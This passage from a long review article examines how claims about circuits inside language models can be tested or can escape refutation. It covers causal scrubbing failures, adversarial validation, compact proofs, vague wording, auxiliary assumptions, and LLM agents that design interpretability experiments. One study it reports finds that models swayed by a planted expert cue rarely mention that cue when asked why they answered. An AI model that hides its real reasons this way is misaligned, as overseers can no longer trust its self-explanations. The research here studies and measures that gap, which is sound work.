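In the simplest case, a false hypothesis passes because it omits an inhibitory component and others that cancel its effect. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that names only the induction head also predicts 10, so it appears complete despite missing two mechanisms. Comparing outputs prompt by prompt wouldn't reveal the omission if the contributions are similar on every prompt.

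Chan and colleagues don't expect such exact cancellation often. They think the risk is higher when a researcher keeps adding helpful components until the score reaches 100%, because the researcher will tend to stop where the effects of the missing parts balance. The risk is lower when the measure is loss on the training distribution, because the model is unlikely to contain parts that only do harm there. The name task is not the training distribution, and on it GPT-2 small does have components that hurt performance, the Negative Name Mover Heads.

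Another counterexample concerns noise. Suppose a model has to produce a weighted sum of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ but has only one neuron, which squares a mixture of the two:

$$(c x_1 + d x_2)^2 = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2$$

The last term is interference. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, it adds an average of $4c^2d^2$ to the squared error. Drawing the whole term from a random input preserves that average. If a researcher instead writes it as two terms of $cd\,x_1x_2$ and draws each from its own random input, the added error halves to $2c^2d^2$. The hypothesis can then leave out something useful, which raises the error by $2c^2d^2$, and still match the model's loss. The parenthesis checker's misleading gains had a similar cause.

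The third counterexample gives the scrubbed model information that the original lacks. The model receives a number and a game mode, which is EASY or HARD with equal probability. It must either guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled value it can't compute, or answer "I don't know".

| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

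The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode, which scores 0.5 on average, and to decline in HARD mode, which scores 0. Overall, the model averages 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the model gives its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Suppose the reference is a HARD input whose correct answer is 1. The test may use the model's output on any input where the hypothesis predicts a 1. Half of these are HARD inputs, on which the model declines, and half are EASY inputs on which it guesses 1. So the scrubbed model is right half the time on HARD inputs and never wrong, for an average of 5. On EASY inputs its average falls to 0.25, because it now declines half the time. The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the original.

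The interpretation graph can compute the hash and pass the answer to the model through the choice of replacement inputs. An overshoot this large would make anyone suspicious, but a smaller one would go unnoticed if the hypothesis also omitted something that lowers the score by about as much.

### An adversary who adds structure

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy they call adversarial validation, in which a critic adds details to a hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important.

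This handles all three counterexamples. The critic can add the inhibitory head, which lowers the predicted logit from 10 to 7, and the researcher then has to explain the missing 3. The critic can also require both halves of the noise to come from the same input, or forbid swaps between EASY and HARD.

To expose a false hypothesis, the critic may need to add only part of the truth. In Scheurer and colleagues' two-bit example, adding that the first bit always matters rules out every swap between different inputs. The error stays at 50%, the same as the model's own, so the test reveals no problem. If the critic instead adds that the first bit matters only when the second bit is 1, the inputs 01 and 11 keep their own outputs, which are both wrong, while 00 and 10 can still swap and are wrong half the time. The error rises to 75%, which exposes the hypothesis.

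A stricter test could use the worst swap allowed under the hypothesis. In the toy example with the wrong threshold, that means always taking A from an input that begins with 4. This raises the error from 4% to 24%, whereas no swap allowed under the correct hypothesis raises it above 4%. But the size of the increase is a poor guide to the size of the mistake. Doing the same at D, by always using its value on (4, 2) when D is true according to the hypothesis, gives an error of 84%.

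In a large model, a worst-case test can also reject a good account. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses an adversary that can remove any set of supposedly inactive circuits, so it could remove those whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive. With 100 inactive circuits, half adding 0.1 to a logit and half subtracting 0.1, the noise normally sums to 0, but the adversary can make it 5. The paper therefore says the adversary should look for systematic defects, where one choice of what to remove changes the output on many inputs. The rule "always take A from an input that begins with 4" would still count as systematic.

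Searching for bad cases can also suggest what an account lacks. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* tested a million prompt pairs, and the worst ones for the name task often involved a kiss or a necklace. The paper proposes that something outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same donor prompt, which had an argument called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

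Incompatible rewrites are still the main obstacle to adversarial validation. If the critic's graph of the toy replaces B with "at least one digit is above 3", a swap of that branch has no obvious counterpart in the original graph, so it is unclear which swaps the joined hypothesis should permit. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, had also spent some time on essentially this problem without solving it when Chan and colleagues wrote. They suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

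Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, argued in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that passing doesn't certify a hypothesis, and he regretted that the original write-up had called the method a test. Researchers using causal scrubbing derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis and compare it with what the model does. A false hypothesis can imply a true prediction, so it can pass. A clear failure is still hard to reconcile with the hypothesis being true, which makes scrubbing more useful for rejecting hypotheses than for confirming them.

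### Proofs in place of samples

Another approach is to use the account to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They assume the worst case for whatever the account leaves out, and call this pessimal ablation.

In the toy example with the wrong threshold, if the account says only that the first digit is above 3, the proof has to allow for a 4, so it can't rely on A being true. It can guarantee the right answer except when the first digit is above 3 and the second isn't, which gives an accuracy bound of 76%. The correct account gives a bound of 96%, the model's real accuracy. The false account weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false, and errors can't cancel because the proof never relies on one error offsetting another.

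Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. According to the account, the head attends much more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. Some of the results were:

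| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without a technique for tightening sums | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row works because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on every simplified input built from the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on the full input. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

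The proofs that take less compute give looser bounds because they minimize parts of the computation separately. Suppose two terms are $10y$ and $10(1-y)$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their minimums gives a lower bound of 0, because the minimums occur at different values of $y$. The technique missing from the last row tightens the bound by moving the part that depends on $y$ from one term to the other before taking the minimums.

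A bound certifies a model's accuracy and supports an explanation of the model only indirectly. Running the model on every input gives the best bound without any explanation, so the evidence for an explanation is that it shortens the proof without weakening the bound too much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. There is some evidence that more accurate explanations get better grades. Among proofs of equal length that treated attention as depending only on a number's size, the bound was tighter for models where this was more nearly true. In the group with the clearest trend, how nearly it was true explained about 41% of the variation in tightness.

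Gross and colleagues found that small approximation errors can compound until the bound a proof gives is useless. They could approximate the matrix that determines attention quite well as a whole. But when they approximated the matrices that multiply to produce it, and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the total error came out orders of magnitude too large. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, and suggest settling for arguments about the typical case. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the models.

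Someone also had to write the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The error bound $\varepsilon$ grows from layer to layer:

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \text{new error at layer } \ell$$

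where $K_\ell$ is the most that layer $\ell$ can magnify a difference in its input. If $K_\ell$ is 3 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound after four layers is already 4. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the paper obtained meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Other researchers use software that verifies properties of neural networks over continuous ranges of values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) ran a circuit and its full model side by side and used a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The guarantee can cover every input within a small distance of a given image, or every replacement activation that a range of inputs could produce, so it doesn't depend on which replacements a researcher sampled. In their experiments on standard vision models, tiny changes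 to the input could break circuits found by sampling. The guarantee covers only how closely the outputs match, so it doesn't confirm what each part of the circuit does.

For language models, such guarantees reach only one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) therefore constructed the set of possible activations separately for each layer. They then bounded how far learned features can depart from the computation they stand in for when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Retraining the features with the verifier in mind reduced the bound by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to remain among the top 20. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted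 next token in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

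## How vague wording and auxiliary assumptions protect a circuit story

The false hypotheses described so far all made predictions that could have failed. Some circuit accounts are never at risk of being refuted. Their wording may fit every possible result, or their supporters may blame each failed test on something other than the account.

### Wording that fits any result

Suppose a researcher claims that the S-Inhibition Heads "are involved in" the name task, then ablates them. A drop in the logit difference supports the claim. So does a rise, since the Negative Name Mover Heads are also involved in the task and ablating them raises the logit difference. If nothing changes, backup heads may have compensated. The claim doesn't specify an effect size either, so a change of 0.04 logits supports it as well as a change of 4. "Represents" and "helps track" are nearly as hard to refute. Researchers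 often accept a probe that can decode the name as enough evidence for "represents", and "helps" leaves the size of the contribution open.

| Vague claim | Claim that could fail | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The S-Inhibition Heads are involved in the name task | Resampling these four heads does more damage than resampling 95% of other sets of four heads from the same layers | More than 5% of the other sets do as much damage |
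| The S-Inhibition Heads represent the repeated name | With their outputs taken from a prompt that reverses the order of the names but repeats the same one, the model still prefers the right name | The model prefers the wrong name |
| Head 0.0 of the parenthesis checker helps track the share of open parentheses | Giving the head a random input on the route that carries the count lowers the loss recovered by at least 20 points | A smaller drop |

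The thresholds are only examples, and they count only if the researcher fixes them in advance. Experiments described earlier refute the second and third rewritten claims, but not the vague versions of those claims. The name swap made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name, and the random input lowered the parenthesis checker's score by only four points.

*Evaluating Explanations* calls an explanation precise if it concentrates its probability on a few outcomes, which the vague versions don't do. Suppose the name swap can give a clearly positive, near-zero or clearly negative logit difference. "Involved in" might give each outcome a probability of one third, while "these heads carry only position" might give 90% to the negative outcome and 5% to each of the others. A negative result would then favour the precise claim by 2.7 to 1, and a positive result would count against it by almost 7 to 1. A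 researcher who uses the vague wording to avoid being contradicted by a positive result also loses the support that a negative result would provide.

"Represents" is an especially vague word because several kinds of evidence seem to justify it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses to add and subtract clock times. Ablating a set of five heads led by this one harmed performance on time prompts much more than on other prompts. The head's activation contained readable information about the task, and restoring that activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. These results might suggest that the head represents the requested operation.

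Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the patch had evidently moved something general about the prompt. Quirke cautions that the study's positive controls don't prove the method could have detected an operation stored in these heads.

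Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how often wording goes beyond the evidence. They sorted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by three levels of causal evidence: association (A and B occur together), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (on this particular input, changing A would have changed B). Ablation, for instance, provides evidence at the intervention level, but they classed the terms "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. In 53.5% of claims, the wording suggested a higher level than the method could reach, or 47% after they excused conventional phrases.

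Those figures are uncertain. A language model did the initial sorting with human oversight, and when seven models repeated it, they all agreed on the level of a claim's wording only 34% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its sorting instructions put the word at the highest level, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured possible misreadings, not whether the findings were wrong. But a word with two accepted senses makes a claim easy to defend after a failed test. Readers can take "encodes" to mean that the model uses the information, and if a test of that claim fails, the writer can say it only meant "can be decoded".

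### Every test includes auxiliary assumptions

Precise wording doesn't solve the whole problem, because an account predicts nothing by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, which are premises outside the circuit story. In a patching experiment on the name task, these might be that the replacement activation adds no false information, that no other component compensates, that the two prompts differ only in the intended property, and that the logit difference measures the right behaviour. If $H$ is the account, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ is the predicted result, then

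$$(H\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\Rightarrow O \qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg O\Rightarrow(\neg H\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_n)$$

A failed prediction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after physicist Pierre Duhem and philosopher W. V. Quine. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) adds that nobody can be sure they have listed every auxiliary assumption.

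Physics has the same difficulty. Newton's law of gravitation predicts the Earth's orbit only if we also assume, for example, that the Sun and the Earth are the only bodies and that they move through a hard vacuum. *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2025) recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's view that scientists will question assumptions like these before giving up the theory.

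How much a failure should count against an account depends on how secure the other premises are. Let $h$ be the probability of the account before the test and $a$ the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions hold, independently of the account. If the prediction always succeeds when everything is true and fails equally often whenever something is false, then after a failure

$$P(H\mid\neg O)=\frac{h(1-a)}{1-ha}$$

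If an account has a probability of 70% and its auxiliary assumptions are 95% likely to hold, a failed test lowers the account's probability to 10%. If the assumptions are only 60% likely to hold, it falls to 48%, and the researcher can reasonably keep believing the account. Poorly tested assumptions therefore protect a story even when nobody is being evasive.

*Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes how particle physicists handle this problem. They keep theoretical assumptions to a minimum and test each auxiliary hypothesis separately, in some cases long before the main experiment. They also judge rival hypotheses under the same auxiliary assumptions. The name swap compares hypotheses in this last way, using the same prompts, replacement and metric for both. The logit difference should be positive if the S-Inhibition Heads carry only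 identity and negative if they carry only position. A bad replacement might have pushed the result towards zero, but it would be an odd coincidence if it produced the result that the rival hypothesis predicts.

### When a revision is acceptable

Sometimes the auxiliary assumption is at fault. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and found Neptune by searching there. One of them, Urbain Le Verrier, later proposed another planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. Both revisions were acceptable because each led to a new prediction that astronomers could test.

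The same standard applies to circuits. After a failed test, a researcher can rescue almost any account by narrowing the range of inputs it covers, positing a backup component, attributing the failure to the baseline or changing the metric. Any of these changes may be correct, but each needs its own test.

Narrowing the inputs a claim covers can remove the cases that would test it. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. In the data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be responding to either property. If someone claims it detects doctors and it then responds to a male nurse, restricting the claim to sentences about doctors would save the claim, but only by excluding inputs that could distinguish the two explanations. By contrast, when Kissane and colleagues revised "position" to "the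 side of 'and'", the new version implied that replacing "and" would disrupt the signal, which they confirmed by experiment.

A hidden backup could explain any ablation that had no effect. But if the backup exists, ablating it together with the original component should do more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Gong and colleagues confirmed this for the Name Mover Heads and their backups.

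Blaming the baseline can be just as convenient, but Zhang and Nanda's explanation for head 0.10 had a testable consequence. If noise had broken the head's usual behaviour, its attention patterns should also look abnormal under noise, and they did.

A new metric is harder to justify, because the researcher can compute several from the same outputs and keep the one that most favors the account. In the dispute over subspace patching, one patch removed almost half of the logit difference but changed only 4.2% of answers, so each side could cite a number in its favor. Anyone who switches metrics after a failure should test the new one on fresh prompts and on accounts already known to be false.

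*Evaluating Explanations* offers a formal version of the complaint about ad hoc repairs. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability $E$ gives to the data already collected and $k(E)$ is its complexity. If an exception for three failed prompts raises the first term by 12 bits but takes 30 bits to state, the repair makes the explanation worse by 18. A short exception could still come out ahead, because the formula uses only old data. The framework treats success on new data as a separate virtue, called fruitfulness, and that is the one a revision has to demonstrate. A better score on the same passages, like those of the revised induction accounts, is not enough.

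### Asking researchers to state their assumptions

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made an early call for riskier claims in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field relied too much on intuition and that this had sometimes produced illusory progress. Their examples included highlighting the "important" parts of an input and giving meanings to single neurons. They still encouraged researchers to start from intuition, as long as it was turned into a hypothesis that could fail.

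Lee and colleagues think causal methods come closer to that standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. When the goal is to debug a model, they ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examine the auxiliary assumptions. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a measured effect supports a particular causal claim. They mainly criticize "validation metric substitution", which means reporting a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating those conditions. For example, a large patching effect shows that the intervention changed the model's output, but the effect could have travelled through a normally dormant pathway.

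They conducted the audit of ten hand-picked papers mentioned earlier. One coder read each paper and recorded the type of causal claim in the abstract, any identification assumptions in the text, any falsifiability test, and whether the paper used a metric in place of the assumptions. No paper had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers fully substituted a metric for the assumptions, and three did so partially. The other two, which kept metrics and assumptions clearly separate, were critiques of existing methods.

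Two coders then classified 30 papers. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and they found metric substitution in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how strictly Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. This larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section, so finding none in 30 is close to guaranteed. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how much each paper disclosed. Lin and Liu say they are documenting a gap, not estimating how common it is.

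They ask papers that use causal language to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

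For the IOI circuit, the list of auxiliary assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues already addressed the first assumption with their completeness tests, so a paper can largely follow the spirit of the proposal without using the section heading.

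Lin and Liu answer three objections to requiring papers to disclose their assumptions. The first is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and they reply that papers can avoid the requirement by dropping causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that the interventions already depend on these assumptions, stated or not. The third is that the disclosure sections would turn into boilerplate, and they reply that reviewers can tell substantive assumptions from a perfunctory checklist, which seems optimistic. Disclosure can't solve the Duhem-Quine problem, because no list of auxiliary assumptions is ever complete, but it does make it harder to introduce a convenient assumption only after a test has failed.

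### Present, important or used

People often say that a language model "knows why" it gave an answer. Eftekharizadeh turned this into a falsifiable claim. In the multiple-choice experiment described earlier, the cue was a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. It raised the rate at which the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Fewer than 2% of the explanations mentioned the expert in two of the models, and 6.4% did in the third.

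The explanation doesn't mention the cue, but the cue could still have influenced it. Eftekharizadeh therefore separated three claims about the activations.

| Claim | Favourable evidence | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A fitted model explained 94–97% of the variation between activations for different cues | Says nothing about use |
| The site matters | Patching in activations from the answering stage moved the output by 0.194 | Activations from a prompt with a different cue moved it by 0.189 |
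| The site carries this specific information to the output | In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue's direction moved the output 0.28% as far as really changing the cue | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels had 61–76% of that effect |

The second row shows why a nonzero patching effect is such weak evidence. The patch changed the explanation stage, but by almost the same amount whichever option the donor's cue had named. In the third row, the result depended on the choice of control. The cue's direction beat random directions with a similar spread to the model's activations. A researcher who used only that control would have reported a success, because the problem appeared only with the scrambled-label control.

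Eftekharizadeh fixed the rule for success before looking at the test data. The interval for $\theta$, the effect of the cue's direction, had to exclude zero. With $\theta_0$ as the effect of a control direction, the upper end of the 95% interval for $|\theta_0|/|\theta|$ had to be below 0.5. The control's effect also had to lie within 0.10 of zero, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. Every control easily met this last condition, but it was uninformative because even the largest cue effect was only 0.0028.

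None of the three main models met the rule. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it when the intervention replaced the cue's component instead of erasing it. But this edit was about three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the one along the random direction, so edit size alone may explain the difference in effect. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this doubt, and did not change the rule. Explaining the result by edit size also relies on an auxiliary assumption, this time against a favourable result. It implies that the advantage should disappear when the edits are equally large, which has not yet been tested.

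The design also cannot separate the effect of which option the expert names from the effect of whether the expert agrees with the answer the model must explain. Changing the first changes the second, so even a clean pass would not show which one mattered.

Eftekharizadeh classes each failure as "not established", as described earlier. That is logically correct, but it means no finite set of failures could refute the broad claim that models use their real reasons when they explain themselves. Only a version of the claim that specifies the site, the intervention and the size of the effect can be refuted.

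### What loose stories are good for

Loose accounts can still be useful before anyone can state a good test. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that free-form studies of attention, guided partly by intuition, have led to fundamental improvements in networks. It also credits the discovery of induction heads with better state space models, an alternative to transformers. The textbook account of induction recovered only 35% of the loss in Redwood Research's test, so an account can be a productive guide while leaving out much of the mechanism. (Its usefulness for designing other networks is not evidence that the omitted parts don't matter.)

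Being precise too early can also commit researchers to the wrong variables. Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the name. If they had built their whole hypothesis around distance, its failure would have looked like evidence against a position signal. The looser term "position" allowed for the later finding about "and". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which scientists had to propose before they could look for them. The first list of variables is unlikely to be the right one.

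Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They also require an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it and trace a chain of causes. These conditions determine whether an explanation is valid. To compare valid explanations, their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, adds virtues such as simplicity and unification, the ability to connect many observations. It finds circuit research weak on unification because most studies explain one task at a time. A rough account of heads that work across many tasks may therefore be worth more than an exact account of one prompt template.

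Virtues other than falsifiability matter because many incompatible explanations can pass the same strict causal tests, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports. The paper discusses choosing between them by their usefulness for a stated goal. On that view, the dispute over subspace patching was partly about goals, since a direction that controls the output may be good enough for steering a model but not for describing how it normally works. But researchers have to state the goal before the test, or they could also rescue a failed account by changing the goal.

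A study can also explore a hypothesis in one stage and risk refuting it in another. Eftekharizadeh used a set of development questions to try out methods, and replaced one that failed. On the test questions, the rules allowed only one planned analysis per model, with no replacements. For Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue's direction had appeared to have an effect on an intermediate set of questions (0.0018, with an interval above zero). On the test questions, the estimate was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

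## Language model agents that turn explanations into experiments

Planning a test this carefully takes time, and a circuit with 26 heads may need dozens of tests. Researchers have begun to give the work to agents, which are language models that run code, look at the results and decide what to do next. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, people usually chose the experiments in earlier automated work, and a language model only interpreted the results, for instance by describing what the texts that activate a neuron have in common. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues showed that an agent could design its own experiments and use the results to revise its hypothesis. Goodfire's *you and your research agent* reports that by 2025 every researcher and engineer at the interpretability company was using AI tools daily.

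### From a description to an experiment

In June 2026, Khan and colleagues introduced HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent that explains circuits someone has already located. It receives a list of components and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs, then works through the components one at a time:

1. Observe: write code to record activations or attention patterns, and summarise what they show. Interventions are not allowed yet.
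2. Propose: state in prose what the component computes, at which tokens, and what it contributes to later components.
3. Plan: write down the prediction to test, the intervention, the activations it needs and the result to expect if the hypothesis is correct.
4. Run: turn the plan into code, with up to five attempts to get it working.
5. Decide: answer "support" or "refute", and choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

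When an experiment refutes a hypothesis, the agent states which part failed and proposes another hypothesis, up to three per component. If none succeeds, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. At the end, HYVE gives each component a role and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

The plan covers much of what a formal hypothesis has to specify, including the expected output. Under the instructions, a missing or reversed effect counts as a refutation. But the agent doesn't have to state in advance how large an effect must be, and it decides whether its own hypothesis passed.

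### A plan that tests its claim and one that skips part of it

One of the test models, like the small compiled transformer described earlier, outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c x a", the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. HYVE observed that the first layer's MLP gave nearly identical outputs for every token except "x", for which its output was very different. It proposed that the MLP signals whether the current token is "x".

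To test this, the agent replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at a different token, and then did the reverse. If the hypothesis is true, the model should respond as if the token itself had changed. On "c x a", giving the "x" the MLP output for "c" should produce 0, 0, 0, and giving the "c" the MLP output for "x" should produce 1, 1, 2/3. The measured effects were 97% and 99% of a full change. This is essentially an interchange intervention, and it tests every part of the hypothesis.

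Another model labels words as spam or not spam, so "Hi offer free" becomes "not spam, spam, spam". Its first MLP checks whether each word is on a list of spam keywords. An agent found that the MLP was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons dominated. It then proposed that the MLP detects spam patterns at particular positions by combining features from previous words. It planned to patch the MLP's output at the spam words and set neuron 31 to its mean, and it predicted that performance would drop.

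Performance should drop whether the MLP combines earlier words or uses only the current one, so the plan doesn't test the claim about combining. A better plan would replace the MLP's output at "free" in "Hi offer free" with its output at "free" in "Hi Hi free". If the MLP uses only the current word, the replacement should change nothing.

An incomplete plan can leave a false detail in the final explanation. In the model that counts "x" tokens, a later attention head attends equally to all the tokens so far, so its average of the MLP's signals is the fraction the model needs. One agent's description was mostly right but added that the head attends more to "x" tokens, which would make the fraction too high. One plan for testing this head was to replace its output with the mean and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. That test could show that the head matters for the fraction,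 but not how it distributes its attention.

### Results on circuits with known roles

Both models come from AgenticInterpBench, Khan and colleagues' benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. A compiler produced each transformer from a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. Further training then made the weights look more natural while keeping each program variable in a known component. Khan and colleagues could therefore derive every component's role from the source program. They sorted the roles into five types, such as detecting a property of one token or moving content between positions.

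They ran HYVE with four language models:

| Model | Role type correct | Task description correct | Plan soundness (0–2) | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because two of the five types apply only to attention heads and the other three only to MLPs. Always picking the most common type for each kind of component would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%, without running anything. The prose descriptions are a harder test. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. The average grades ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

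The agents were best at proposing hypotheses that fit the observations. In a sample of 17 components, the observations fully supported 16 hypotheses from each of the three stronger models but only seven from Qwen. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans for testing its hypotheses, but almost half of its code failed, often because of mistakes with array shapes or the software library. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often left part of the hypothesis untested. The soundness scores are rough because they come from the same 17 components and the two human raters agreed only modestly (0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

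Khan and colleagues then removed the validation stage, so the first hypothesis went straight into the final explanation. The share of correct task descriptions fell by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.4, 10 with Claude, 14 with Gemini and 1 with Qwen. Testing helped, but many descriptions were right without it, partly because the agent can often infer the task from the input-output examples. HYVE's instructions are to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism the agent found.

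The same problem appeared when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted 31 of the tasks without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the model, and in four it never loaded the model and worked from the examples. Yet it described the task correctly as often as HYVE did with the same language model (76.7%), so a score for the final description doesn't show whether the agent tested anything. HYVE did better than Claude Code on the roles of individual components.

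### Backup heads in an arithmetic circuit

To try HYVE on a naturally trained model, Khan and colleagues used a published circuit from Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". They chose ten components and worked out their roles by hand. One attention head carries A to the final token, and setting its output there to zero cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. Another head carries B. A main head and two backups carry C, so removing the main head lowers accuracy only to 75%.

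Head 16.1 is the second backup. HYVE, running on Claude, first proposed that it was a main carrier of C and predicted that ablating it would lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't change, so the agent rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup that matters only when the other two carriers of C are missing. It tested this by ablating all three heads, which could have refuted the new hypothesis, but accuracy fell much further, as the hypothesis predicted.

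Khan and colleagues also included components that look important but aren't. For example, the last MLP's output points strongly towards the right answer when converted directly into token scores (a technique called the logit lens), but setting that output to zero lowers accuracy by only one point.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
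| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had described the most tasks correctly on the benchmark, but here it often took signals like the last MLP's as evidence of a causal role. Ten components are too few to rank the models. Still, the reversal suggests that small circuits compiled from programs don't test the important skill of ignoring activations that correlate with the answer but don't affect it.

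### Reciting a published circuit

Khan and colleagues left the name task out of their benchmark because an agent might already know the answer. Tal Haklay and colleagues had shown how serious this problem is in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). They built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, averaging 14 tool calls per component, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass did about equally well.

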